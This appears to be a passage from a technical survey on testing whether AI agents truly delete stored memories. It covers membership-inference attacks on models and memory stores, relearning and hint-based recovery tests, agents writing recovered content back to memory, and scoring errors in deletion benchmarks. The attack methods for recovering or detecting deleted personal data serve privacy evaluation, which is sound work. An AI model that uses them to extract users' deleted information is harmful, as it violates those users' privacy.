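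The examiner already knows the target memory and only has to decide whether this agent once stored it, not extract it. The examiner can therefore succeed even if the agent passes every recall test.

### Scoring the guesses

The examiner gives each agent a score and labels it "deleted" if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deleted-from agents that get this label, and the false positive rate is the share of twins that get it. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the examiner's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random deleted-from agent scores higher than a random twin, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

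The invented households from the three-arm comparison provide two simple clues:

| Clue that the agent once held the message | True positives | False positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives the gate code | 23% | 0% | 0.615 |
| It books a firm other than Tarn | 81% | 36% | 0.725 |

With 100 agents in each arm, there are 10,000 pairs. For the code, the deleted-from agent wins 2,300 pairs and ties the other 7,700, so the AUC is (2,300 + 3,850)/10,000 = 0.615.

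The booking clue has the higher AUC, but it is a poor basis for an accusation. If an examiner searches 1,000 accounts, ten of which once held the message, the booking clue flags about eight of those ten and 356 of the other 990, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. The code clue flags only two or three of the ten, but none of the others. This is why researchers often report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less. If deletion fails completely for a few users, the AUC can still be near 0.5 even though an examiner can identify those users with near certainty.

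Asking more questions can turn a weak clue into a strong one. Suppose each deleted-from assistant has an 81% chance of avoiding Tarn on each booking, each twin has a 36% chance, and the bookings are independent. If the examiner requests ten bookings and flags any assistant that avoids Tarn at least eight times, the true positive rate is 71% and the false positive rate is 0.6%. Repetition would not help if 36% of the twins always avoided Tarn and the rest never did.

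Measuring a low false positive rate takes many twins. None of the 200 twins in Saleh and colleagues' main experiment gave the code, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

### From trained models to unlearning

Hayes and colleagues credit Shokri and colleagues with the first membership attacks on machine-learning classifiers. The attacker trains "shadow" models that imitate the target model. The attacker chooses the training data for these shadow models, and so knows which examples each one was trained on. The attacker can then train a second classifier to distinguish a model's outputs on its training examples from its outputs on other examples.

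Researchers later used such attacks to check whether a model had unlearned something. Other unlearning tests also rely on comparisons. Ramesh cites two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, that evaluate how unlearning affects both forgotten and retained information. TOFU compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the data that should be kept.

A weak attack makes an unlearning method look better than it is. Many studies applied one attacker to all examples, but Hayes and colleagues found that a separate attacker for each example was much stronger. A single threshold works poorly because any model gives a common phrase a high probability, whether or not it trained on that phrase, and may give a strange phrase a low probability even after training on it. Hayes and colleagues also found that two leading unlearning methods made over half of the remaining training examples easier to detect.

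The result also depends on which examples are tested. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that random samples are mostly examples that are hard to detect anyway. When they targeted vulnerable seven-token sequences, their attack found up to 54% of the unlearned sequences at a false positive rate of 1%. For agents, this suggests testing unusual memories, such as a rare diagnosis, as well as typical ones.

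They also distinguish a privacy game from an efficacy game. In the privacy game, an attacker sees only the unlearned model and decides whether an example was unlearned or never in the training data. In the efficacy game, an evaluator decides whether an output came from the unlearned model or a retrained one. The efficacy game is closer to comparing an agent with its twin. A method can do well in one game and badly in the other.

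A failed attack is weak evidence of deletion, partly because the remaining data can change later. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) warns that a training example can become detectable after other people's examples are removed. Something similar could happen in an agent. While the store holds the complaint about the broken lamp, the assistant and its twin may both avoid Tarn every time, which hides any remaining effect of the courier rule. If the user then deletes the complaint, the twin may start booking Tarn while the assistant still avoids it.

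Some attacks also now need less computation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on fine-tuned models that needs only two forward passes and no extra training. It focuses on the words a model predicts wrongly, where memorisation shows most clearly, but it requires access to the model's word probabilities.

### Asking what a database contains

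An agent's memory store resembles a retrieval database, a collection of documents that software searches for text to put into a model's prompt. In *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) asked such systems directly whether they held a given passage. Their best prompt quoted the passage and asked whether it appeared in the context, yes or no. They tested two collections, medical questions and company emails, storing 8,000 passages from each and leaving out 2,000.

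The average AUC across three models was 0.80 from the answers alone and 0.90 with word probabilities. False positives varied widely, which these averages don't show. One model, Flan-UL2, answered yes for every stored medical passage, but also for 61% of those that were not stored.

Anderson and colleagues then instructed the models to reply "unanswerable" to such questions. Llama 3's true positive rate on the medical passages fell from 95% to 9%. Flan-UL2 still answered "yes" for 67% of the stored passages, but now for only 2% of the others, so the defence made each "yes" much stronger evidence that a passage was stored.

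Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoided suspicious requests. They wrote 30 ordinary yes-or-no questions about the contents of a document and compared the system's answers r_i with the correct ones g_i:

S = (1/n) Σ (1[r_i = g_i] − λ · 1[r_i = "don't know"])

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is included because they observed that "I don't know" is a stronger sign of a missing document than a wrong answer is. Across three collections and four models, the AUC was between 0.93 and 0.99, but the true positive rate at 1% false positives ranged from 26%, for a system with an AUC of 0.95, to 91%.

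Stored memories are harder to detect in agents because entries are short and related entries can imply each other. In *MRMMIA*, Chen, Pang and Wang (2026) had a model write five questions about each candidate memory and pair each question with a follow-up such as "How do you know that?" The follow-up helps distinguish stored facts from guesses. In one example, the store recorded that a credit card app sends out promotions, but not that the user receives them through the app. The agent said that she kept up with the promotions when asked only what she did with the app. When a question also asked for supporting evidence, the agent said only that she "likely" received them there.

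With a Mem0 store and one set of personal conversations, an attack adapted from Naseh and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.97 but found 0% of the stored items at a false positive rate of 1%. The attack with follow-up questions reached an AUC of 0.99 and found 72% at the same false positive rate, but it found 0% when the follow-ups were removed. Telling the agent not to confirm or deny its memories only lowered the share found from 72% to 69%.

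### In the store now, or ever there?

These attacks on databases and memories test whether an item is in the store now. Chen, Pang and Wang mainly count an item as present only if an identical entry exists. Once the software deletes Monday's message, the correct result under this rule is "absent", even if a summary still contains the gate code. An attack can therefore be correct without testing for residue.

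To test whether an agent once stored an item, an examiner has to compare agents that had the item deleted with twins that were never exposed to it. Thresholds based on agents that still hold the item can be misleading. For example, an attack that looks only for high avoidance of the firm Tarn would miss an assistant that books Tarn more often than its twin does.

### Removing an exchange from a frozen model's memory

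Ramesh, who heads the company Vy Labs, tested whether it is possible to tell that something was once stored in a memory inside Gemma 3. The model's weights stayed fixed. As the model reads a conversation, it computes a key and a value for each token, and each pair forms one row of the memory. To write the next token, the model compares a query with the keys to get attention weights, then uses them to combine the values.

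Ramesh recorded which exchange each row came from and added a gate that gives each older row a coefficient. The gate changes row i's attention weight from a_i to

ã_i = m · a_i α_i / Σ_j a_j α_j

Here α_i is the row's coefficient and m is the total attention the model gave to the older rows. If three rows have attention weights of 0.2 each and coefficients of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, their new weights are 0.3, 0 and 0.3. The total stays at 0.6, and the middle row no longer contributes.

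Deleting an exchange excludes its rows and recalculates the coefficients of the remaining rows. These coefficients must add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(0.7n), where n is the original number of rows. If a deletion would remove more than 30% of the rows, the remaining coefficients cannot add up to 1, so the software has to rebuild the memory. With ten rows, for example, each coefficient can be at most 1/7, so removing four rows leaves six whose coefficients can total only 6/7.

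Later rows are harder to deal with because the model computed them while it could still read the deleted exchange. Ramesh therefore compared the edited memory with two references. The first, the local refit, independently recalculates the gate on the surviving rows to check that the software made the edit correctly. The second, the full rebuild, reruns the model on the conversation without the exchange, so it recomputes the later rows too. It leaves the assistant's later replies unchanged, including any copies of the deleted fact.

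Let p_edit, p_refit and p_rebuild be the probabilities each version gives to the next token after a question. The two measures are

Δ_refit = KL(p_edit ‖ p_refit)

Δ_rebuild = KL(p_rebuild ‖ p_edit)

KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/Q) when outcomes follow P. It is zero if the distributions match. The second measure is large if a token is plausible with the rebuilt memory but the edit makes it very unlikely.

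Across 32 questions about 16 long conversations, Δ_refit never exceeded 1.75 × 10⁻¹⁶ nats (units of natural logarithm), which is practically zero. But the software's faster update failed its checks at least once in every conversation, and the software used a refit instead. The agreement therefore shows that two calculations on the same rows gave the same result, but does not test for influence within those rows.

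The full rebuild gave a different picture. These are averages for the ten conversations in which the model could recall the target before deletion:

| Memory | Distance from full rebuild (nats) | Fall in the target's log probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange kept | 9.03 | 0.00 |
| Model told to forget | 6.03 | 0.53 |
| Exchange's rows given less weight | 0.30 | 6.30 |
| Exchange's rows removed | 2.15 | 8.33 |
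| Full rebuild | 0.00 | 6.57 |

Removing the rows made the deleted answer less likely than it was in the rebuilt memory, which had never stored it. The gap was 1.75 nats, so each token of the answer was roughly a sixth as likely. Ramesh notes that an attacker with a reference model could look for unusually low probabilities as well as high ones.

### The membership attack

For the membership test, Ramesh used short TOFU records about fictitious authors. The attack tests whether the probabilities of the answer's tokens look more like those from memories with the record or without it. The test covered 16 records, with 512 memories from which the software had deleted a record and 512 that had never stored it.

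| Deletion method | AUC, all records pooled | Median AUC, record by record | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows removed | 0.517 | 0.67 | 0.53–0.73 |
| Rows given less weight | 0.556 | 0.81 | 0.45–1.00 |

The attack looks almost like guessing when the scores for removed rows are pooled, but it did better than chance on each of the 16 records considered separately. Ramesh suggests that the scores may have different scales for different records. An extreme invented example shows how much pooling can hide. Suppose the first record's twin scores 10 and its deleted version 11, the second record's twin scores 20 and its deleted version 21, and so on up to 160 and 161. The attack separates every record perfectly, but the pooled AUC is only 136/256, or 0.53.

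The evidence for any single record is weaker. If the 512 draws on each side were divided equally among the 16 records, each record had 32 memories per side, and an AUC of up to about 0.64 could arise by chance. The lowest value, 0.53, is therefore weak evidence on its own. But if the attack were no better than chance and the records were independent, all 16 AUCs would exceed 0.5 in only about one in 65,000 experiments.

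An AUC of 0.67 is still far from certainty, and this attacker had unusual advantages. They knew the exact answer. They could also read token probabilities and calibrate using memories they had built with and without the record, neither of which someone using an ordinary chat window could do.

Recall tests found much less. In 96 longer conversations, the model disclosed the deleted answer in 15 after the edit, 13 after a full rebuild, and at least 54 when it was only told to forget. Ramesh's data cannot establish that the disclosure rates after editing and rebuilding are equivalent, but a tester who looked only at disclosures would see little difference.

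Which deletion method is better also depends on which of the two measures is used. Giving the rows less weight left the model closer to a full rebuild than removing them did, but made past membership easier to detect. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different records and versions of Gemma. But a small average distance from the twin doesn't guarantee that an examiner will fail to detect that the memory was once stored.

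### Traces of the deletion itself

An examiner may be able to detect a deletion without finding any of the deleted content. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the remaining data reveals from what the pattern of deletion reveals. In the paper's example, a company deletes an employee's salary band, along with the team and job title that would help someone infer it. If team and title help predict a salary only when it is high, their deletion suggests that the salary was high.

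An agent's store could reveal deletions in similar ways. If the software redacts the household profile entry to "Deliveries: gate [redacted], avoid [redacted]", the entry still shows that the user gave a gate code and objected to a courier. A twin's profile would have no such entry. Deleting the whole line would remove this clue but could also remove delivery details that the twin still has.

Missing entries can also show that something was deleted. Ohrimenko's system numbers messages in sequence, so someone who could read the store would see which numbers were missing. Many missing numbers would suggest that many replies had depended on the deleted message. The system doesn't save the deletion request by default, and Ohrimenko warns that any saved copy must stay out of later prompts.

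Refusals can reveal a deletion in conversation. Suppose the assistant answers "You haven't told me" when the user's guest asks for the alarm code, but "I can't discuss that" when the guest asks for the gate code. The difference suggests that the gate code was once stored. A tester can look for such differences by asking about the target and about similar details that the user never supplied, then asking the twins the same questions.

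Timing is another clue. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that databases often remove data in later maintenance, which may show up in logs or as a change in speed. They suggest grouping deletions and adding unrelated work to make the deletions harder to spot.

A second kind of twin can test whether the assistant reveals what was deleted or only that something was. This twin never receives the target but deletes something unrelated, such as a note about a dentist. If an examiner can tell the assistant from an ordinary twin but not from this one, the assistant reveals that the user deleted something, but apparently not what.

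### Is this stricter than users need?

The membership game is probably too strict a test for many requests. An agent can lose it because of residue, but also because of harmless damage, such as a missing summary about the sofa. A user who has changed their mind about Tarn needs the assistant to stop acting on the rule, and may not care whether an expert could detect that the rule once existed.

Hiding that a memory was ever stored matters more when that fact is itself sensitive. Someone who deletes a conversation about an abortion clinic may not want anyone with access to the account to learn that it took place. Even a redaction mark under "medical appointments" could cause harm.

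A target with few possible values is also easier to identify, because an examiner can test each one. Suppose an attack on a deleted gate code had a true positive rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 1%. Testing all 10,000 possible codes would produce about 100 false alarms and, with 72% probability, the right code. The examiner would have narrowed the possibilities to about 100 without the assistant stating the code.

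An operator could set a limit instead of demanding that the agent and its twin be indistinguishable. Chakraborty and colleagues propose limiting how much the system can change an observer's beliefs about the deleted value, compared with what the observer could have inferred before the database stored it. The (ε, δ) definition introduced earlier for comparing an agent with its twin gives such a limit:

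true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no examiner could identify more than about 1.1% of the agents that had the memory deleted at a false positive rate of 1%. A true positive rate of 72% at the same false positive rate would require ε to be at least 4.3. A failed attack does not show that the agent stays within the limit.

Meeting the stricter standard need not take longer. On eight short records, Ramesh's implementation took a median of 25 seconds to edit the gated memory, while rebuilding the memory of the unmodified Gemma model without the record took 0.7 seconds. Rebuilding takes longer as the conversation grows, so it may not be faster for an assistant with a year of history.

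## Does partial re-exposure rebuild the deleted content faster?

The household assistant may reveal nothing about Monday's message when a tester questions it, and then recover the content a month later when the user mentions something related. To check for this, the tester can run a relearning test, which re-exposes the agent to a hint, a fragment or a related document after the deletion and measures whether it needs less re-exposure than its never-exposed twin to produce the deleted content. The idea comes from experiments on model weights, where re-exposure means further training.

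### Relearning in model weights

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on text that was related to the deleted content but did not contain the answers they later asked for. A Llama 2 model that had unlearned material about the Harry Potter books answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After retraining on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger, it answered "Hermione Granger". A Phi-1.5 model similarly recovered the titles of invented authors' books after retraining on questions and answers that omitted those titles. The invented books are the cleaner test, because Llama 2's original training data would also have included text about Hermione. On both datasets, more than 70% of attempts to recover the answers succeeded after light unlearning, and the success rate fell with heavier unlearning.

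Retraining on public text also worked. After one model had unlearned hazardous knowledge, its answers averaged 1.27 out of 10, as graded by a language model. Retraining it on general articles about the same subjects raised the average to 6.2. Some of this gain may come from improved fluency, since the unlearned model's answers were partly gibberish.

To find out when relearning works, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" sometimes followed "Anthony", and then made it unlearn them. They retrained it on the beginnings of the lists, stopping at "Anthony" each time, so it never saw the pair again. If the original data had repeated the pair seven times, the model completed it in 8% of tests after seven retraining steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. If the data had contained the pair only once, the model never completed it. The choice of retraining text also mattered:

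| Retraining text | Tests in which the model produced the pair |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Gibberish contains no information about the pair, so the 9% recovery is roughly what any further training would produce. Only recovery above 9% is evidence that related text brought the pair back.

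*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies unlearning by whether retraining can reverse it and whether it also damages other knowledge. In the model Yi-6B, the effect of a single unlearning request was mostly reversible and did little damage to other knowledge. One method lowered accuracy on the forgotten data from 78.9% to 71.0%, and retraining restored it to about 77%. Long series of requests could make accuracy collapse on all data, sometimes permanently. Adversarial prompts and five worked examples in the prompt could not reverse a collapse even where retraining could, so a model can fail every question a tester asks and still hold the information.

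However, these figures come from retraining on the forgotten data itself, which would also teach the answers to a model that had never seen them. The study counts unlearning as reversible if accuracy returns to nearly its original level, and this criterion does not distinguish recovery from new learning. Retraining on unrelated text restored accuracy more slowly, but that result is better evidence of recovery because unrelated text cannot teach the answers.

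Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use a design that avoids this problem. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%, having split the facts so that the two groups reveal as little as possible about each other. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, where guessing would score about 25%:

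| Unlearning method | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – |
| Base method | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Base method, restricted to minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Base method with filtered updates | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Base method with both changes | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Xiao and colleagues trace the recovery to the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. These vary mostly along a few directions, the dominant components. Unlearning mainly shifts the representations along those directions, and retraining easily shifts them back. If σ_k² is the variance along direction k, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant, the share of the shift that retraining reverses is approximately

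1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

If retraining reverses 95% of the shift along a dominant direction, it reverses only about 26% along a direction with a tenth of the variance. The researchers therefore restrict unlearning to the low-variance components.

That restriction did little by itself, lowering accuracy after retraining from 55.8% to 52.0%. Most of the improvement came from an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the training updates, which lowered accuracy to 37.2% on its own. Combining the two lowered it to 31.6% and reduced the score on a general knowledge test by only 0.4 percentage points. The combination slows relearning, but a more persistent attacker might still recover more of the deleted content.

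Other work suggests that relearning can be very quick. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites 2026 studies in which forgotten knowledge returned after retraining on data the model was supposed to keep, or even after a single training step.

### Counting the hints an agent needs

An agent with fixed weights cannot relearn through training, so re-exposure means adding new text to its context or memory store, such as a cue in a question, one component of a code, a related document or a whole new conversation. Hu and colleagues thought a similar attack might work through the prompt alone, but did not test it. Results on relearning through training do not necessarily apply here, because a hint changes only what the software retrieves and what the model reads.

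Psychologists have a much older form of the test. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much less time it took to learn them again. This saving could reveal some memory of a list that Ebbinghaus could no longer recite. Ebbinghaus compared relearning with the first learning of the same list. For an agent, the never-exposed twin provides the comparison:

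savings = (n_twin − n_deleted) / n_twin

Here n is the number of hints each agent needs before it produces the target. Suppose the user told the assistant a five-word phrase for couriers, "otter violet ladder copper fern", and then deleted it. The tester reveals the words one at a time, asking for the whole phrase after each. The twin needs all five words because it cannot guess any of them, while the assistant needs only two because a surviving note contains the other three. The savings are (5 − 2)/5, or 60%.

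Savings of 100% mean that the agent needed no hint, so an ordinary recall test would have caught the failed deletion. Negative savings mean that the agent needed more hints than its twin. This could happen if a leftover instruction makes it refuse to discuss the phrase even when the user supplies it again. If the hints never spell out the phrase, the twin may never produce it, so the tester has to limit the number of hints. If the agent succeeds after two hints and its twin still fails after ten, the savings are above 80%.

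The measure also works for influence on actions. For the courier rule, the hints could be mild complaints about Tarn, such as one about a late parcel. The tester counts the complaints needed before 90% of the assistants in each arm avoid the firm. If the twins need four and the assistants that deleted the rule need one, the savings are 75%.

No published study appears to measure how recovery from a persistent text store changes as the number of hints grows, so this design is a proposal. Xie and colleagues' "relearning" questions test the learning of new facts instead.

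A single savings figure can hide failures, so a tester should report the whole curve. These invented results are for the courier phrase, with 100 agents in each arm:

| Words revealed | Deleted-from agents that give the phrase | Twins that give the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 31 | 0 |
| 2 | 34 | 0 |
| 3 | 34 | 0 |
| 4 | 35 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

The median agent in each arm needs five words, which gives savings of zero. The averages are 3.63 and 5 words, which give savings of 27%. Neither figure shows that one word is enough to recover the phrase from nearly a third of the agents. The sudden jump after the first word also suggests that some stores may still have contained the full phrase, and that one word was enough for the search to find it.

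### How a hint brings content back

Suppose the evening summary, which mentions both the gate code and the courier rule, survives the deletion of Monday's message. A month later, the user writes, "The plumber will need the gate code, 6192, on Tuesday." The software searches the store for related entries and copies the summary into the prompt, which brings back the courier rule even though the hint did not include it.

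Here the hint works as a new search query, so it can find the kind of evidence that searches missed in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. An ordinary message about a plumber retrieves the summary, which a tester may never find by asking only "Which couriers should you avoid?"

A hint can also complete a set of fragments, giving the agent what *MemCut* calls a sufficient set. Saleh and colleagues found that no model could produce a three-part code when the store held only the region and the word. Supplying the number would presumably let the agent assemble the code. It would need only this one part, while a twin would need all three, so the savings would be (3 − 1)/3, or 67%.

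If the fragments come from records the user chose to keep, such as the two notes about the landline, they help the twin just as much. The savings would then be zero even though the code was still obtainable, so the tester should also report the disclosure rate.

A hint that appears only in the tester's question influences one answer. If the software saves the hint, the effect may be permanent, because the model may read the surviving summary while writing the new entry and could write a new profile line such as "Plumber: gate 6192. Avoid Tarn." A tester should therefore run two versions, one that gives the hint and asks the question in the same session, and one that lets the agent save the hint and asks in a later session.

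Since exact deletion always gives zero savings, positive savings that exceed random variation suggest that some residue remains. Zero savings are much weaker evidence of complete deletion, because the hints may not have led the search to a surviving record.

### Controls for the hints

A hint may give away the answer. The twins' success rate measures this directly, because they receive the same hints and have no other source for the target. If most twins succeed after a hint, results from that hint onwards provide little evidence about deletion.

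Xiao and colleagues' split between training facts and test facts suggests a better design for agents. The tester puts two unrelated details in one message, deletes the message, repeats one detail and tests for the other. Monday's message already suits this design. After deleting it, the tester tells the assistant the gate code again and asks it to book a courier. The code gives a twin no reason to avoid Tarn, so any extra avoidance in the deleted-from arm must come from something that survived the deletion. Over many trials, this could reveal a shared summary without giving the assistant any hint about couriers.

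The order of the hints can change the result. In the courier phrase example, a surviving note contains the last three words, so the assistant needs only the first two as hints. If the tester reveals the words from first to last, it needs two hints and the savings are 60%. If the tester reveals them from last to first, it needs all five and the savings are zero. In a random order, it needs four on average, for savings of 20%. A tester should randomise the order, and use the same order for an agent and its twin.

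Unrelated hints serve as a placebo. In the name experiment by Hu and colleagues, gibberish raised the success rate from 0% to 9%. An irrelevant message might have a comparable effect on an agent, because it could push an earlier refusal out of the context window or change which entries the search returns. The tester should give some agents in both arms unrelated messages of the same length as the hints, such as one about a dentist's appointment, and subtract any effect these have.

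Repeated questions give an agent more chances to guess. Ramesh asked 18 questions about deleted records and sampled 200 answers to each. After the records' rows were removed from the model's memory, three questions produced the exact deleted phrase at least once. The same three did so when the memory had never stored the records. The phrases appeared in only 0.28% of sampled answers after deletion and 0.42% without exposure. Without the never-exposed comparison, a tester would have counted three leaks, although the model could apparently guess those phrases. A savings test should therefore give both arms the same number of attempts after each hint.

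As in other recall tests, the agent may save an early answer and repeat it later, so the tester should restore a clean copy of the store before testing each number of hints. Testing zero to five hints then takes six runs per agent.

If the provider fine-tunes its model on conversation logs, the weights can also change during the test. In their survey, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing any state that a recovery test alters with a reference altered in the same way. For a savings test, this means using one fixed version of the model in both arms. If the test deliberately includes fine-tuning, the twins need the same fine-tuning on their own logs, which lack the target. Switching off the memory store afterwards would show whether the weights had begun to supply the answer.

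The survey also recommends including strings that the system never learned, because a recovery attack can itself supply the right output. For the courier phrase, the tester could give the same kinds of hints for a second phrase that nobody ever gave the assistant. If the assistant completes that phrase too, the hints must have revealed it. A further control distinguishes hints about the same topic from hints with the same wording or format. An assistant might recover a phrase only because the hint copied the layout of its notes. The tester could check this with a hint that uses the same layout for another subject.

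### The nearest existing comparison

Ramesh also ran a relearning test with a never-exposed comparison. It covered six records and tested the memory inside a Gemma 3 model rather than a store of text. The recovery score is 0 for memories that never stored a record and 1 for memories that still hold it, much like the fraction used earlier to compare the three arms.

In Ramesh's tests, neither updates on related data nor examples in the prompt rebuilt much of the deleted content. With the records' rows removed, recovery stayed near zero after as many as 256 updates, and was about 0.01 with up to eight examples, none of which contained the target. Such examples did expose suppression, bringing recovery close to 1 when the model still held the record and had only been instructed to forget it.

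Six records are too few to rule out a small effect or an occasional failure. The study also measured how much the model recovered, not how many fewer hints it needed. Fragments in a text store could behave differently from numerical rows inside a model. Even if the agent doesn't relear­n a deleted record faster, its memory may not match one that never held the record, because the membership attack described earlier could still detect that the record was once stored.

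### Agents that remind themselves

An agent can re-expose itself to deleted content, without a user or tester, by saving a recovered answer to its own store.

Saleh and colleagues tested whether this write-back makes later recall more likely. They took agents that had just recovered a deleted code and made three copies of each one's state. One copy saved nothing, one saved the recovered code, and in the third a filter blocked the save. In a new session without the earlier conversation, they asked each copy for the code again. The table gives the change in later recall when the agent saved the code, with 95% confidence intervals, for two sets of invented users:

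| Model | First set (percentage points) | Second set (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +15.8 (7.9 to 25.0) | +14.7 (6.7 to 22.7) |
| Mistral | 0.0 (−5.4 to 5.4) | +7.1 (1.8 to 14.3) |
| Phi-3 | −1.3 (−3.8 to 0.0) | −5.4 (−13.5 to 2.7) |

The first Qwen figure is the rise from 64 to 76 codes mentioned earlier, and the second is a rise from 58 to 69 out of 75. Even without write-back, Qwen recalled 84% of the codes in the first set, because the summary that had leaked them was still in the store. Write-back would probably matter more if the first recovery had depended on a lucky hint, since the agent could use the saved copy next time instead of needing the hint again.

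The scoring method also affected the result. When the researchers asked Qwen for a different answer format, its score on the first set fell from 72 to 55 of 76 after a save, even though every reply contained the code. The small negative figures for Phi-3 are therefore weak evidence that saving a code makes an agent less likely to repeat it.

The filter keeps a keyed fingerprint of the deleted code and rejects any new entry that matches it exactly. It blocked every attempted save in this experiment, but it did not remove the summary, so later recall was the same as when the agent saved nothing. It would also miss a copy with different capitalisation or spacing. If the user later deliberately gave the assistant the same code again, the filter would presumably reject that too, unless the operator could lift the block.

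A saved answer can also remain after the residue it came from is deleted. Suppose the assistant reads the gate code from the surviving summary and saves "Told the plumber 6192." If the operator later finds and deletes the summary, the new entry still contains the code. The operator could trace that entry through lineage records only if the records linked the assistant's answer to everything in the prompt that produced it.

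*Agentic Unlearning* describes a larger loop of this kind, called backflow, in which the saved content comes from the model's weights. A fact that survives in the memory store can also enter the weights if the provider trains on the agent's data. The paper proposes cleaning the memory store before the weights, so that retraining does not draw on text that still contains the target.

The experiments show more clearly that both places matter than that content flows between them. These are the results on a set of medical exam questions:

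| What the researchers cleaned | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 0.637 |
| The memory store only | 85.7% | 0.621 |
| The weights only | 74.3% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the store brought the AUC closest to 0.5, the value for guessing. But compared with cleaning the weights alone, it lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by only 1.3 percentage points, about as much as the result varied between runs. In a separate test of the full loop, searches retrieved the forgotten entries 100% of the time before deletion and never afterwards. This confirms that the deletion worked in the store, but a test of backflow would have to keep the agent running and check whether new copies appeared.

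Some agents retrieve deleted material again. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, deleting the output of earlier tool calls from a coding agent's context made the agent retrieve that output more often, while it retrieved the remaining output no more often than before. The household assistant could reopen the calendar invitation that contains the gate code. A twin with access to the same calendar might open it too, which would leave no savings. If the assistant opens the invitation more often than its twin does, a surviving note or plan may be the reason.

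Tests that end soon after the deletion cannot detect any of these loops. Xu and colleagues note in their survey, for example, that Chen and colleagues did not test whether later interactions could restore the canaries they had deleted. A tester could run the assistant and its twins through the same scripted month of messages after the deletion, with writing to the store switched on. Each week, the tester would copy every store and question the copies, to keep the questions from contaminating the originals. If disclosure rose from 2% to 20% among the assistants and stayed at zero among the twins, ordinary use would be rebuilding the deleted content from residue. If it rose equally in both groups, the script would be supplying the content again.

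## How can a deletion test give the wrong answer?

Suppose a tester asks 30 assistants for the deleted gate code and records that all 30 failed to give it. The deletion may have worked, or the assistants may have given the code while the scoring program searched for it in the wrong place. Saleh and colleagues found this scoring error in their own benchmark.

### When the scoring program misses the answer

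Saleh and colleagues asked each model to reply in JSON, a text format that stores information in named fields. They originally told each model to put the code in a "value" field inside a larger object, but the scoring program looked for "value" only at the top level of the reply. A model that followed the instructions exactly therefore scored zero.

In a test with 104 invented users, Mistral and Phi-3 both had official scores of zero, although 77 of Mistral's replies and 78 of Phi-3's contained the code. The instructions had told the models to put the code somewhere the scoring program didn't look. When the researchers corrected the instructions, the scores rose to 75 and 78. They had originally set up the test for Qwen, which often ignored the instructions and put the code where the program looked for it, and this probably hid the mistake. Correcting the instructions lowered Qwen's score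 from 73 to 64. Mistral and Phi-3 had also scored zero in an earlier run, but the researchers hadn't kept the replies, so nobody can tell how many contained the code.

The answer format also reversed the apparent result of the write-back experiment, which compared agents that saved a recovered code with copies that did not. These are the results for 76 Qwen agents in a new session:

| How the researchers counted recoveries | Code not saved | Code saved |
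|---|---|---|
| Official score, corrected format | 64 | 76 |
| Official score, original format | 72 | 55 |
| Code anywhere in the reply, original format | 76 | 76 |

Saving the code seems to help recall in the first row and harm it in the second. In the third row, every agent gave the code in the original format, whether or not it had saved the code, so the fall from 72 to 55 reflects only where Qwen put the code. The rise from 64 to 76 also supports only a modest conclusion, because the agents that saved nothing could all still produce the code when asked for a different format.

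A comparison group that kept the code would have immediately revealed the problem with the zero scores for Mistral and Phi-3, because agents that still have the code should not score zero. Testers should also store every raw reply and search its full text for the target.

A deletion test can also give the wrong answer if it asks the wrong questions. In one strategy that Saleh and colleagues tested, a language model was supposed to choose each question, but a leftover placeholder always chose the direct one. This would have made the strategy look identical to asking the direct question. After they fixed the error, the strategy recovered 55% of the codes in the first set of users, compared with 68% for the direct question.

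### When a judge reports leaks that did not happen

A string search cannot detect a reworded diagnosis, so some testers use a language model to judge whether a reply reveals the target. Yao and colleagues also ran such a judge on twin agents that had never been exposed to the target. It reported leaks in 34% of those cases, and they dropped it. One possible cause is that a judge given the target mistakes vague replies for leaks, such as an offer to find an appointment "near your home".

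A tester must therefore run every probe on the twin. Because the twin never received the target, any leak reported for it is a false alarm or a lucky guess. Comparing the judge with a human is useful but does not replace this check. An annotator agreed with Xie and colleagues' judge on 98% of a sample, but that sample mixed many kinds of question, and a judge could do well overall while failing on one kind.

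A tester can try to correct for false alarms instead of discarding the judge. If the judge reports leaks in a share f of clean cases and catches a share s of real leaks, then

true leak rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

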